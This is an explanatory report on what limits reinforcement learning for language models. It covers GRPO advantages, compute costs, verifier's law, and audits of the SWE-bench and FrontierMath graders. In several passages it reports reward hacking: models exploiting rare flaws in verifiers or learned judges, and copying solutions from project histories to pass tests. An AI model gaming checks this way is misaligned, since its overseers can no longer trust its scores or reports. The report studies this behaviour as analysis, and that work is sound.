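# Whether verifiability or generation cost limits reinforcement learning for language models

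## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what each step costs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A large language model produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so its behaviour is the text it writes, such as a solution to an equation, a repair to a computer program, or a series of commands that fills in a spreadsheet. Developers have relied heavily on the method since 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check.

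People disagree about what now limits reinforcement learning for language models. Some say the main difficulty is scoring, because much valuable work has no answer key. Others say it is the computing cost of generating so many attempts. A third group argues that scoring and computing both depend on a supply of good tasks, and that good tasks are scarce. The three groups often use the same words for different costs, so this section goes through the training procedure and the cost of each step.

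### The training loop

A training run starts with a collection of tasks and a model that has learned to write by predicting existing text. Each task consists of a prompt and a verifier, which scores the model's work. The verifier can be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, or a second model.

At each step, a program draws some tasks from the collection, and the model makes several attempts at each one. An attempt is one complete output, including any reasoning, tool use and the final answer. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so its attempts at the same task differ. If the task requires more than a written answer, each attempt takes place in an environment, such as a copy of a code repository where the model can edit files and run commands. The verifier then scores every attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers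 that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens in the higher-scoring attempts more probable. The next step starts from the new weights.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of this kind in unusual detail. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, or 512 attempts per update of the weights. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 late in the run. The verifier was a set of rules that compared final answers with a key for mathematics and ran the code against test cases for programming. Correct formatting also counted toward the score. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

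Large training systems split this work between two groups of chips, a "generator" that produces attempts and a "trainer" that updates the weights. In the simplest arrangement, each group waits for the other. Open-source systems now run both groups at once, and the trainer sends new weights to the generator while attempts are still in progress (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026, *RL Systems Mind the Gap*). Parts of an attempt then come from slightly outdated weights. Learning still works when the attempts are somewhat stale, but degrades when they are too stale.

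### From scores to weights

Most openly documented runs convert scores into weight changes with some variant of GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of an older algorithm, PPO. PPO needs a second model, typically about as large as the one in training, to estimate how well an attempt should be expected to go. GRPO does without the second model and takes the average score of the group of attempts at the same task as its estimate. Each attempt receives an "advantage":

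advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. If two attempts in a group of eight pass and score 1, and the other six fail and score 0, the mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages sum to zero across the group. The update makes the tokens of the passing attempts more probable and those of the failing attempts less probable, and it weights each passing attempt three times as heavily as each failing one.

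The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

| Attempts that pass | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none fail |

In the first and last rows every score equals the mean, so every difference is zero. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator.) A group in which all attempts pass or all fail therefore gives no information about how to do the task, although the developer has paid to generate eight attempts. The weights may still change a little for reasons unrelated to solving the problem. DeepSeek's version of GRPO includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy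 of the model, and a formatting score can vary among attempts that are all wrong. Such groups are common enough to matter. In one coding run that Chen and colleagues measured, the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt.

Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and some researchers object to it. It enlarges the advantages in lopsided groups, as the rows for one pass and seven passes show. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the division gives more weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts score alike, but that removing it weakens the signal from hard tasks on which a few attempts succeed, which may be the ones most worth learning from. In practice the choice seems to matter little. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation,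 dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all, and found that the three performed similarly.

In pre-training, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text, the text already exists, every token in it is a target to predict, and the model can process a whole passage in parallel. Reinforcement learning starts from prompts alone, so the model has to write the material it will learn from, token by token, and under the scheme above each attempt receives a single score. GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same advantage, so when an attempt passes by luck, training also reinforces any mistakes in it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) equates one token of reinforcement learning with 5/3 tokens of ordinary training, counted in arithmetic operations. Six attempts of 2,048 tokens, the setting in that paper, therefore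 take as much compute as training on 20,480 tokens of text, but they provide six scores instead of 20,480 targets.

### The bill for one task

If G is the number of attempts in a group, the cost of using one task in one run is roughly:

G × (cost of generating an attempt + cost of running the environment + cost of scoring) + price of the task ÷ number of runs that reuse it

Chen and colleagues report that G is usually 8 or 16, and they raise it to 64 for hard tasks such as writing low-level code for graphics chips. A developer pays the first part of the cost each time a run returns to a task, but pays the second part, for the task itself, only once.

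The formula has no separate term for updating the weights, though Wilhelm and Kao (2026) include one, next to generation and scoring, in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* By the usual rule of thumb, the update takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token the model trains on, while generation takes two per weight for each token it generates. Generation still takes more machine time, because writing one token after another leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused and the longest attempts hold up the rest. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, metered the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the larger reasoning model, with 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning took 68,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) for generation and 27,400 for the trainer, whose processors sat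 idle about 75% of the time, waiting for attempts. Generation accounted for 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to that model. These attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and at that length the formula loses little accuracy by including the update in the cost of an attempt.

DeepSeek put the price of the R1-Zero run at $202,000, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The run had 10,400 steps of 512 attempts, or 5.3 million attempts in total, so one attempt cost about 4 cents and a group of 16 about 61 cents, including scoring and weight updates. The mathematics prompts came from past competitions, so the last term of the formula was probably small. Tasks made to order are more expensive. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, heard prices of mostly $200 to $2,000 per task. Even $200 would pay for about 330 of R1-Zero's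 groups. This comparison understates the cost of generation for long software tasks, however, because each attempt at one costs far more than 4 cents.

Arguments about the limits of reinforcement learning conflate four quantities: the cost of generating attempts, the cost of scoring them, the cost of making tasks, and the reliability of the verifier. The cost of generation, which here includes running the environment, depends on the length of the attempts, the size of the model and the time its tools take. The cost of scoring depends on the verifier, and the cost of making tasks depends on the labour of the people who write and test them. The verifier's reliability determines how much the developer gains from this spending, but it is not a separate cost. A verifier that accepts wrong answers costs no more to run than a sound one, but the developer then pays full price for updates that push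 the model in the wrong direction.

Discussions of "verifiability" often conflate how reliable scoring is with how much money or computing power it takes, but a scoring method can do well on one and badly on the other. Checking answers to a mathematics problem against a key is reliable and takes little computing power. Running a thin suite of software tests also takes little computing power, but it is unreliable. A panel of experts may be reliable, but paying it to read five million attempts would be prohibitively expensive. DeepSeek avoided using learned judges to train R1-Zero because of both problems. It had found that models learn to exploit the judges in long runs, and retraining the judges takes additional computing power.

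Wilhelm and Kao trained small models on mathematics under a fixed computation budget and varied the verifier. Scoring by rules took almost no computation, while a judge model that graded the reasoning step by step took a noticeable part of the budget. With the judge, the share of computation spent on weight updates in the best split they observed, as measured by each verifier's own scores, fell from about 72% to about 44%. They measured little benefit from the richer scoring. The best accuracy under each of five kinds of scoring fell between 69.8% and 71.4%, on a test of 500 questions where chance alone moves a result by about two points. They used small models, only two attempts per task and few repeat runs, so the results are weak evidence about large models.

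Developers can also shift spending from one item to another. DeepSeek wanted to train on 7,655 competitive programming problems whose original test cases were not public, so it had a model write programs that generate candidate tests. It discarded tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed wrong ones. This work took place before training, so it counts toward the cost of the tasks. It made the verifier reliable, and the verifier then cost no more to run than any other test suite. This overlap is a large part of the case for the third camp's position, because a verifier is part of a task.

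### How much computing power reinforcement learning uses

Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the pre-training of the underlying model at 2.66 million hours on the same chips. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 3.75% to the pre-training time, the figure Khatri and colleagues give.

Reinforcement learning compute then grew quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. They used 100,000 GPU-hours on a single run, about as many as DeepSeek had, but on newer chips and with a model of only 8 billion weights, compared with DeepSeek's 671 billion. Their whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

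Morrison and colleagues supply the best measured figures from 2026. The final reinforcement learning run for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model took 95,900 GPU-hours, or 9% of the 1,050,287 used for pre-training. That share excludes earlier experiments, failed runs and discarded settings, which add proportionally much more to reinforcement learning than to pre-training. Over the whole Olmo 3 project, reinforcement learning used 1.4 million GPU-hours, which is 17% of the total (excluding the generation of synthetic training data) and about a third of what pre-training used. For each GPU-hour in the final runs, the developers used about eleven on the work leading up to them. Olmo 3 is small compared with the projects of the leading companies, which almost never report such a breakdown. The tenfold increases they report from one model to the next suggest that reinforcement learning's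 share has risen well past R1-Zero's 3.75%, but aren't enough to work out the current figure.

### What makes a limit binding

In this report, the binding limit is the input on which one more dollar would improve the model most. It is not necessarily the largest expense. Generation took 87% of the energy in the Olmo 3 example, but spending the next dollar on better tests might still have improved the model more. A cheap input may also be the limit if the run has too little of it.

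A developer who could move money freely between inputs would do so until an extra dollar brought the same return on each, and then no single input would be the limit. Claiming that one input is the limit therefore implies that something prevents the developer from moving money this way. There may be no reliable verifier for the work at any price, people who can write good tasks may take months to find and train, or chips may be sold out. The inputs also depend on each other. Extra attempts are useless on a task the model always passes, and harmful where the verifier rewards the wrong thing.

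The limit can therefore differ by domain. Competition mathematics has answer keys and plenty of existing problems, so generation is the obvious candidate for the limit. Training on office work in commercial software requires a working replica of the software and tasks that someone must write by hand. For an essay or a research plan, the first doubt is whether anyone can score the result consistently.

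The binding limit can also change from year to year, as models improve and budgets grow. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such a shift in small models. They trained the models on records of human chess games, then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles, where a program can check every move. For each total budget, they looked for the split between the two stages that gave the best result. With a model of 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, the model was too weak for more attempts to help much. At large budgets, further pre-training brought smaller gains, and more attempts became the better use of the budget. These results are for accuracy on a single attempt. When the measure was whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded,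 additional pre-training was often the better use of the budget, so the binding limit also depends on what the developer wants.

The trend need not continue. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) derives mathematically the best division of a budget among pre-training, training on worked examples, and reinforcement learning for a simplified learner. The best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and then falls. It also rises when the worked examples contain more errors in their intermediate steps. Neither the chess models nor the equations can supply a percentage for a commercial model many thousands of times larger. But in both, the best division changes with the size of the budget even when the tasks and the verifier stay the same.

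## The case that reliable checking is the limit

The idea that a machine can learn only what it can check is older than language models. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that an AI system can hold knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". Otherwise a person has to judge whether the system is working and repair it when it isn't. Sutton also noted that checking even a statement as simple as "There is a book on the table" is hard, because the machine needs some account of what seeing the book and picking it up would be like.

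For language models, the argument is that they improve quickly on tasks where a program can reliably score their attempts, and slowly on other tasks. If so, additional money should go to better verifiers rather than more attempts.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the observation that checking a solution often takes far less work than finding one. Solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid. Building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, yet a layperson can quickly see whether it works. From this gap he derives "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable, in his sense, to the extent that it meets five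 conditions:

1. Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
2. Fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the score ranks many solutions to one problem, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

His reason is that a neural network learns most when it takes many training steps and each step carries a lot of signal. The R1-Zero run made 5.3 million attempts. At three seconds per check, one machine would need about six months to score them all, and a thousand machines would need four and a half hours. The speed and scale of checking therefore determine how many steps fit into a run, and whether those steps go in the right direction depends on objective truth and low noise. A continuous score helps when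 every attempt in a group fails, because ranking the failures lets the algorithm favour the least bad.

Wei concedes that most benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) mark solutions only as right or wrong, and suggests averaging the marks over many problems to get a continuous reward. That average can rank two models, but it can't rank two attempts at the same problem, which is the comparison GRPO makes.

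Wei's main example is Google's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly proposes solutions to a single problem and a program scores them. One problem was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. This meets all five conditions, since a program can check that the pieces fit and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. But AlphaEvolve searches for one answer and does not retrain the model, so its success is better evidence of the value of a good score than of how well training carries over to new problems.

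Many tasks are easy to check only because someone did the work beforehand. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics competition and a thorough set of software tests. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, calls this privileged information, because the developer has it during training but the model does not have it when a user asks something new. Kim points out that without the key, checking the final answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the checker would have to derive the answer again. Mathematics is therefore "verifiable" partly because it has many problems with known answers.

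### Why progress is uneven

Andrej Karpathy reaches a similar conclusion in *Verifiability* by comparing AI with earlier software. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether a programmer could specify the work as fixed rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he argues, the best predictor is whether a program can verify the work, because a model can then practise it. The practice environment must be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one.

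Karpathy uses this to explain why the same model can excel at some tasks and do poorly at others. Models improve quickly at mathematics, programming and anything resembling a puzzle with a correct answer, possibly beyond the best human experts. They improve more slowly at creative and strategic work, and at tasks that mix real-world knowledge with common sense. They can get better at these only if skills from their training happen to carry over, or by weaker means such as imitating human examples.

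By April 2026 Karpathy had added a second cause, the labs' choices about training. In a talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". His example was the jump in chess ability between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributed to the chess data in the training mix. A summary of the interview, reprinted by MarketNews, gives a rough formula in which a spike in capability is the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value.

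The chess example weakens the original thesis more than Karpathy seems to acknowledge. Programs could already check chess moves before GPT-4, so verifiability can't explain why one model played much better than its predecessor. Companies may also have trained hardest on code because it sells. Fast progress in programming would then reflect their spending as well as how easily they could score the work.

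### How much of the law is about cost

Two of Wei's conditions, speed and scale, concern the time and money needed to score answers. Karpathy's demand for efficiency concerns the time and money needed to make attempts, which the rival explanation treats as the limit. So a task can fail either test for lack of money or time, even when everyone would agree on the right answer. Wei gives the example of a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes a moment to propose but years to test, and more agreement about what counts as healthy would barely shorten the testing.

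The claim that verifiability is the limit differs from the claim that cost is the limit only in the remaining conditions, which are objective truth, low noise and a score that separates better attempts from worse ones. This narrower claim implies that a developer with plenty of chips would still make little progress, because the scores would be wrong or uninformative.

Wei's evidence doesn't settle whether reliable checking is the limit. He observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also says that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't would struggle to become popular. AI has therefore solved many tasks that are easy to check, but there is little evidence of whether it fails on tasks that are hard to check, because few people built or followed benchmarks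 for those.

Alperen Keles, whose earlier writing on the subject Wei recommends, offers an opposite counterexample, a task that is perfectly checkable but still hard to learn. The task is splitting a large number into its prime factors. A program can check an answer by multiplying the factors together, but the result doesn't show how wrong a wrong answer is, and Keles argues that there are no known patterns for a model to learn by practising. (He exaggerates in calling the known methods little better than brute force. They are much faster than trying every divisor, though still far too slow for the 600-digit numbers common in cryptography.) A model could learn to carry out a standard factoring algorithm step by step, but Keles doesn't count that as getting better at factoring the way a player gets better at chess. He concludes that the limit is "verifiable progress", meaning that the verifier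 has to indicate which of two attempts is closer.

Wei could fairly reply that factoring fails his fifth condition, and that his law covers only tasks that are possible to solve. But both replies make the law less informative. The law depends heavily on the "possible to solve" condition, because even a flawless right-or-wrong verifier doesn't help on a task that the model never solves.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

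Much of the appeal of verifier's law comes from the sense that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. John Wentworth disputes this in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He suggests that the intuition comes from P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture doesn't show that checking is easier than solving in general.

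In Wentworth's own example, checking is harder than generating. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. A reader of the post offered a more practical example. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but it is very hard to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that such cases matter little when one person delegates work to another. If it's unclear whether the program will stop, the customer can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Similarly, whoever multiplied the primes could hand them over along with the product. A verifier in reinforcement learning could follow this policy by failing every attempt it can't confirm. It would reject some correct work, but training would push the model towards work that is easy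 to check. The policy only helps if a correct attempt can be made easy to check with reasonable effort, which often isn't possible for a forecast or a business strategy.

Wentworth answered that checking gets hard when it has to cover every case and something is searching for cases the check misses. Peer review looks easier than writing a paper because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. He argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. Christiano countered that a person can usually confirm a specific security hole once somebody points it out, if necessary by carrying out the attack. That is a good argument for using AI to criticise AI, though confirming one hole doesn't establish that there are no others.

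Wentworth's picture fits reinforcement learning better. A human contractor who wants to be paid might never stumble on an odd flaw in the acceptance test. A model in training makes millions of attempts, and the algorithm reinforces whatever passes, so the model can learn to exploit even a rare flaw regularly (a problem known as reward hacking). The verifier has to hold up under that many attempts even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

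Formal proof avoids the difficulty only if someone has translated the problem correctly into a formal language such as Lean. Checking proofs in ordinary mathematical prose is extremely labour-intensive, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, but a program can check any proof written in Lean. Epoch had AI translate 18 of the 68 problems in that collection, and it warns that errors may remain. Keles makes the same point about software, where even a perfect prover doesn't help someone who has stated the wrong theorem.

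### Faulty verifiers in code and mathematics

The strongest recent support for the view that reliable checking is the limit comes from programming and mathematics, which are usually considered verifiable. In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI examined the graders of three prominent benchmarks and found serious faults in all three.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code before the fix, and its solution must pass tests that the model never sees. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found material flaws in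 59.4% of those problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem asks for a diagram tool that reads Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a programmer who solves the problem but picks another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these problems came from a repair to a mathematics library that fixed three faults, and the tests check all three even though the description mentions only one.

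The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems that a strong model often failed, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 if the other 362 are sound. But if a developer trained a model like o3 on all 500, the problems it always passes would give no signal. Everything it could still learn would come from the 138, where the flawed share is 59% rather than 16%. The model would fail some of the flawed problems on every attempt, which would waste computing. It would pass others now and then by guessing a hidden function name, and training would reward those lucky guesses. As a model improves, the verifier's errors can make up a growing share of what is left to learn from.

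OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, then classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Software engineers, working in groups of five per task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

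Some tests had the opposite problem and were so thin that incomplete repairs passed. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's original recommendation, audited 100 randomly chosen tasks, partly with Anthropic's model Claude. Lenient tests were among the main problems it found. One task is to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. In another task, a correct solution fails because the tests come from a version of the project that contained a bug.

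The scores suggest that models were passing broken tasks. The best pass rate on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound one would reach only 70%, so at least ten points of the top score would have come from broken tasks. Tests that check too little could explain some of these passes, and memorization could explain more, since OpenAI had found that leading models could reproduce fixes for the older benchmark's tasks from memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories.

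Checking can be unreliable even for mathematics problems with a single correct answer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems by expert mathematicians, which Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader gives one point if the answer is correct. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

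Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before the benchmark's release, and Epoch AI commissioned second reviews of a random sample, which put the error rate at about 1 in 20. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The two reviews may not have counted the same things as errors, but a gap that large implies that the experts missed many. Correcting the errors raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A benchmark with many wrong answer keys can still rank models broadly correctly, because the wrong keys lower every model's score. In training, a wrong key fails every correct attempt at its task, and if an attempt happens to match the wrong answer, the algorithm reinforces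 it.

Outside mathematics and code, the company FutureHouse compared the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, with published research. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that 29% ± 3.7 points of the text-only answers conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. FutureHouse blames the incentives under which the benchmark was compiled. A search for questions that models get wrong tends to collect questions with wrong answer keys, and developers who look for hard training tasks run the same risk.

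All of these graders belong to benchmarks, so they are only a proxy for the verifiers that companies use in training, which are mostly private and could be better or worse. A developer can easily discard training tasks that no attempt passes, which would remove many of the overly strict tests. But few training tasks are likely to get the attention of three engineers or a panel of mathematicians, and a company that needs tens of thousands of tasks may well collect them from public code, as the makers of SWE-bench did. The audits show that careful people with strong reasons to get a verifier right often fail, even in the easiest fields, but they don't measure how much those failures reduce model improvement.

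They also don't show that the failures are permanent. OpenAI says flaws have recently become easier to find because models can now inspect tests, solutions and edge cases in much greater depth. Its agents, supervised by a researcher, identified 80% as many broken SWE-bench Pro tasks as the engineers did. If developers can get reliable verifiers for code and mathematics by paying for this kind of inspection, faulty tests in those fields mainly add to the cost of making tasks. The claim that reliability is a hard limit would then have to rest on work for which nobody can write an answer key or a test.

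## The case that the cost of attempts is the limit

Even with a perfect verifier, a developer has to pay to generate each attempt. On the rival view, this cost is the main limit on reinforcement learning. A model writes thousands or even millions of tokens for each score, and on hard tasks most attempts fail. If so, making attempts cheaper would improve models more than improving verifiers would.

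### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, set out the best-known form of this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compares how many bits of information a model receives per token in pre-training and in reinforcement learning. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

In pre-training, identifying the next token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has learned only how common each token is gains about 11 bits from seeing the right one. Once the model can also use the preceding text, the next token is fairly predictable and adds about 3 bits, which Ord takes as the figure for most of pre-training.

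A pass or a fail carries at most 1 bit, however long the attempt is. Ord assumed that the reasoning models of the time wrote at least 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives under 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guessed a million tokens per attempt, which gives at most a millionth of a bit per token. Pre-training supplies about three million times as much information per token as that.

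Ord warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn from a score, and that it may learn less. A verifier that gives partial credit could convey more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

### Why so few bits can change so much

The R1-Zero run shows that a simple bit count predicts results badly. The run raised the model's accuracy on AIME about fivefold. Leaving aside the score for formatting, its 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, pre-training supplies that much in 1.8 million tokens, roughly the text of a dozen novels, and nobody would expect a dozen more novels to raise accuracy by that much.

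The usual explanation is that some bits are far more useful than others. Ord himself accepts that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board matters very little. Beren Millidge takes the point further in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). A developer can collect a model's own successful attempts and train the model to predict them token by token, which extracts many more bits from the same text. If the number of bits decided how much a model learned, this would easily beat reinforcement learning, but Millidge reports that it usually does worse. He cites no experiment and calls his essay speculative, but the comparison is useful because it changes the training objective while keeping the text nearly the same.

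*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) offers a reason why the signal isn't lost in the noise. If a model makes k attempts at a prompt, the pass/fail scores carry at most k bits, and most of the other information in the attempts is noise. But features that help the model succeed correlate with the score and irrelevant ones don't, so the useful features stand out over many attempts. A worked example has no score to show which parts matter, so the model has to learn all of them.

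Ord argues that the shortage of information reduces the breadth of what a model learns but not the depth. Reinforcement learning has long produced superhuman specialists, such as DeepMind's Go programs. But training a DeepMind system on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. Pre-training on text, by contrast, improved models at thousands of things that nobody had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics. Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce fewer such unplanned gains, and progress on chosen benchmarks to be a weaker sign of ability elsewhere.

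The results from 2026 fit the first half of this claim well. Even after a generous deduction for broken tasks, the best score on SWE-bench Pro more than doubled in eight months, and companies train heavily in that field. The evidence on breadth is weaker. Millidge also holds that reinforcement learning sharply improves the rewarded task and leaves others unchanged or slightly worse, but he offers this as an explanation of uneven abilities and doesn't measure it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) notes that much of the effort since OpenAI's o1 and o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning to new domains beyond mathematics and code. We would expect this if skills carried over poorly and companies had to train for each field separately. It also makes Ord's claim hard to test, because a model that improves in ten fields may have trained on all ten. A fair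 test would need skills that a developer had demonstrably left out of training, and the leading companies disclose little about what they train on.

### What a hard task costs

A score carries a full bit only if the model passes half the time. At other pass rates the result is less of a surprise. For a pass rate s, the average information in one score is:

bits per attempt = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

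At a pass rate of 2%, this comes to 0.14 bits. Seeing the correct answer to such a task would provide −log₂ 0.02, or 5.6 bits, about forty times as much. The table also shows the chance that every attempt in a group fails and the average cost of one success, assuming attempts of 500,000 tokens and an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens.

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | All 16 fail | All 64 fail | Tokens per success | Cost per success |
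| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 1 million | $10 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% | 0.1% | 5 million | $50 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 72% | 27% | 25 million | $250 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% | 94% | 500 million | $5,000 |

At a 2% success rate, the model needs an average of 50 attempts for one success, which takes 25 million tokens and costs $250. A group of 16 attempts costs $80, and 72% of the time every attempt fails, which gives GRPO no training signal from the task. A group of 64 fails entirely only 27% of the time, but it costs $320, more than the cheapest made-to-order task that Barber and Denain heard about. The average cost per success is still $250 with the larger group.

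The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Bits per sample* that a model with a very low initial pass rate would spend most of its training where the scores carry almost no information. If every tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much as going from 1% to 10%. Learning at such low pass rates is also erratic, because a batch contains either no successes or a rare one that dominates the update. Patel concludes that pre-training must first raise the pass rate enough for reinforcement learning to work. Millidge, who otherwise defends reinforcement learning against arguments based on bit counts, agrees.

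Reinforcement learning can work from a 2% pass rate when each attempt takes little compute. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model with a billion weights very early in its pre-training, using GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from about 2% to about 18%. For some of the early versions of the model, though, runs with certain random seeds did not improve at all. The 2% is also an average, so the model may solve some problems fairly often, and those would supply most of the training signal. Solutions to school arithmetic are short, so even fifty attempts at a problem take little compute. A low pass rate requires far more compute when each failed attempt takes half a million tokens.

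### How much training time generation takes

In most measurements from 2026, generation took between half and four fifths of training time. At the low end, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) used a model with 32 billion weights and output lengths taken from commercial traffic. Generation took 49% of each step, or 58% when the outputs were lengthened to imitate extended reasoning. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured nearly 70% in *EfficientRollout*. *Selective Rollout* (2026) measured about 95% when training small agents in a simulated household.

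Nearly all these papers propose ways to speed up generation, so their authors had a reason to pick settings where it is slow. But the Olmo 3 developers were building a model, and generation still took 71% of the GPU-hours in their final run. *psRL* (2026) argues, however, that for newer workloads speeding up generation alone is no longer enough, because the way agents sample their attempts has changed.

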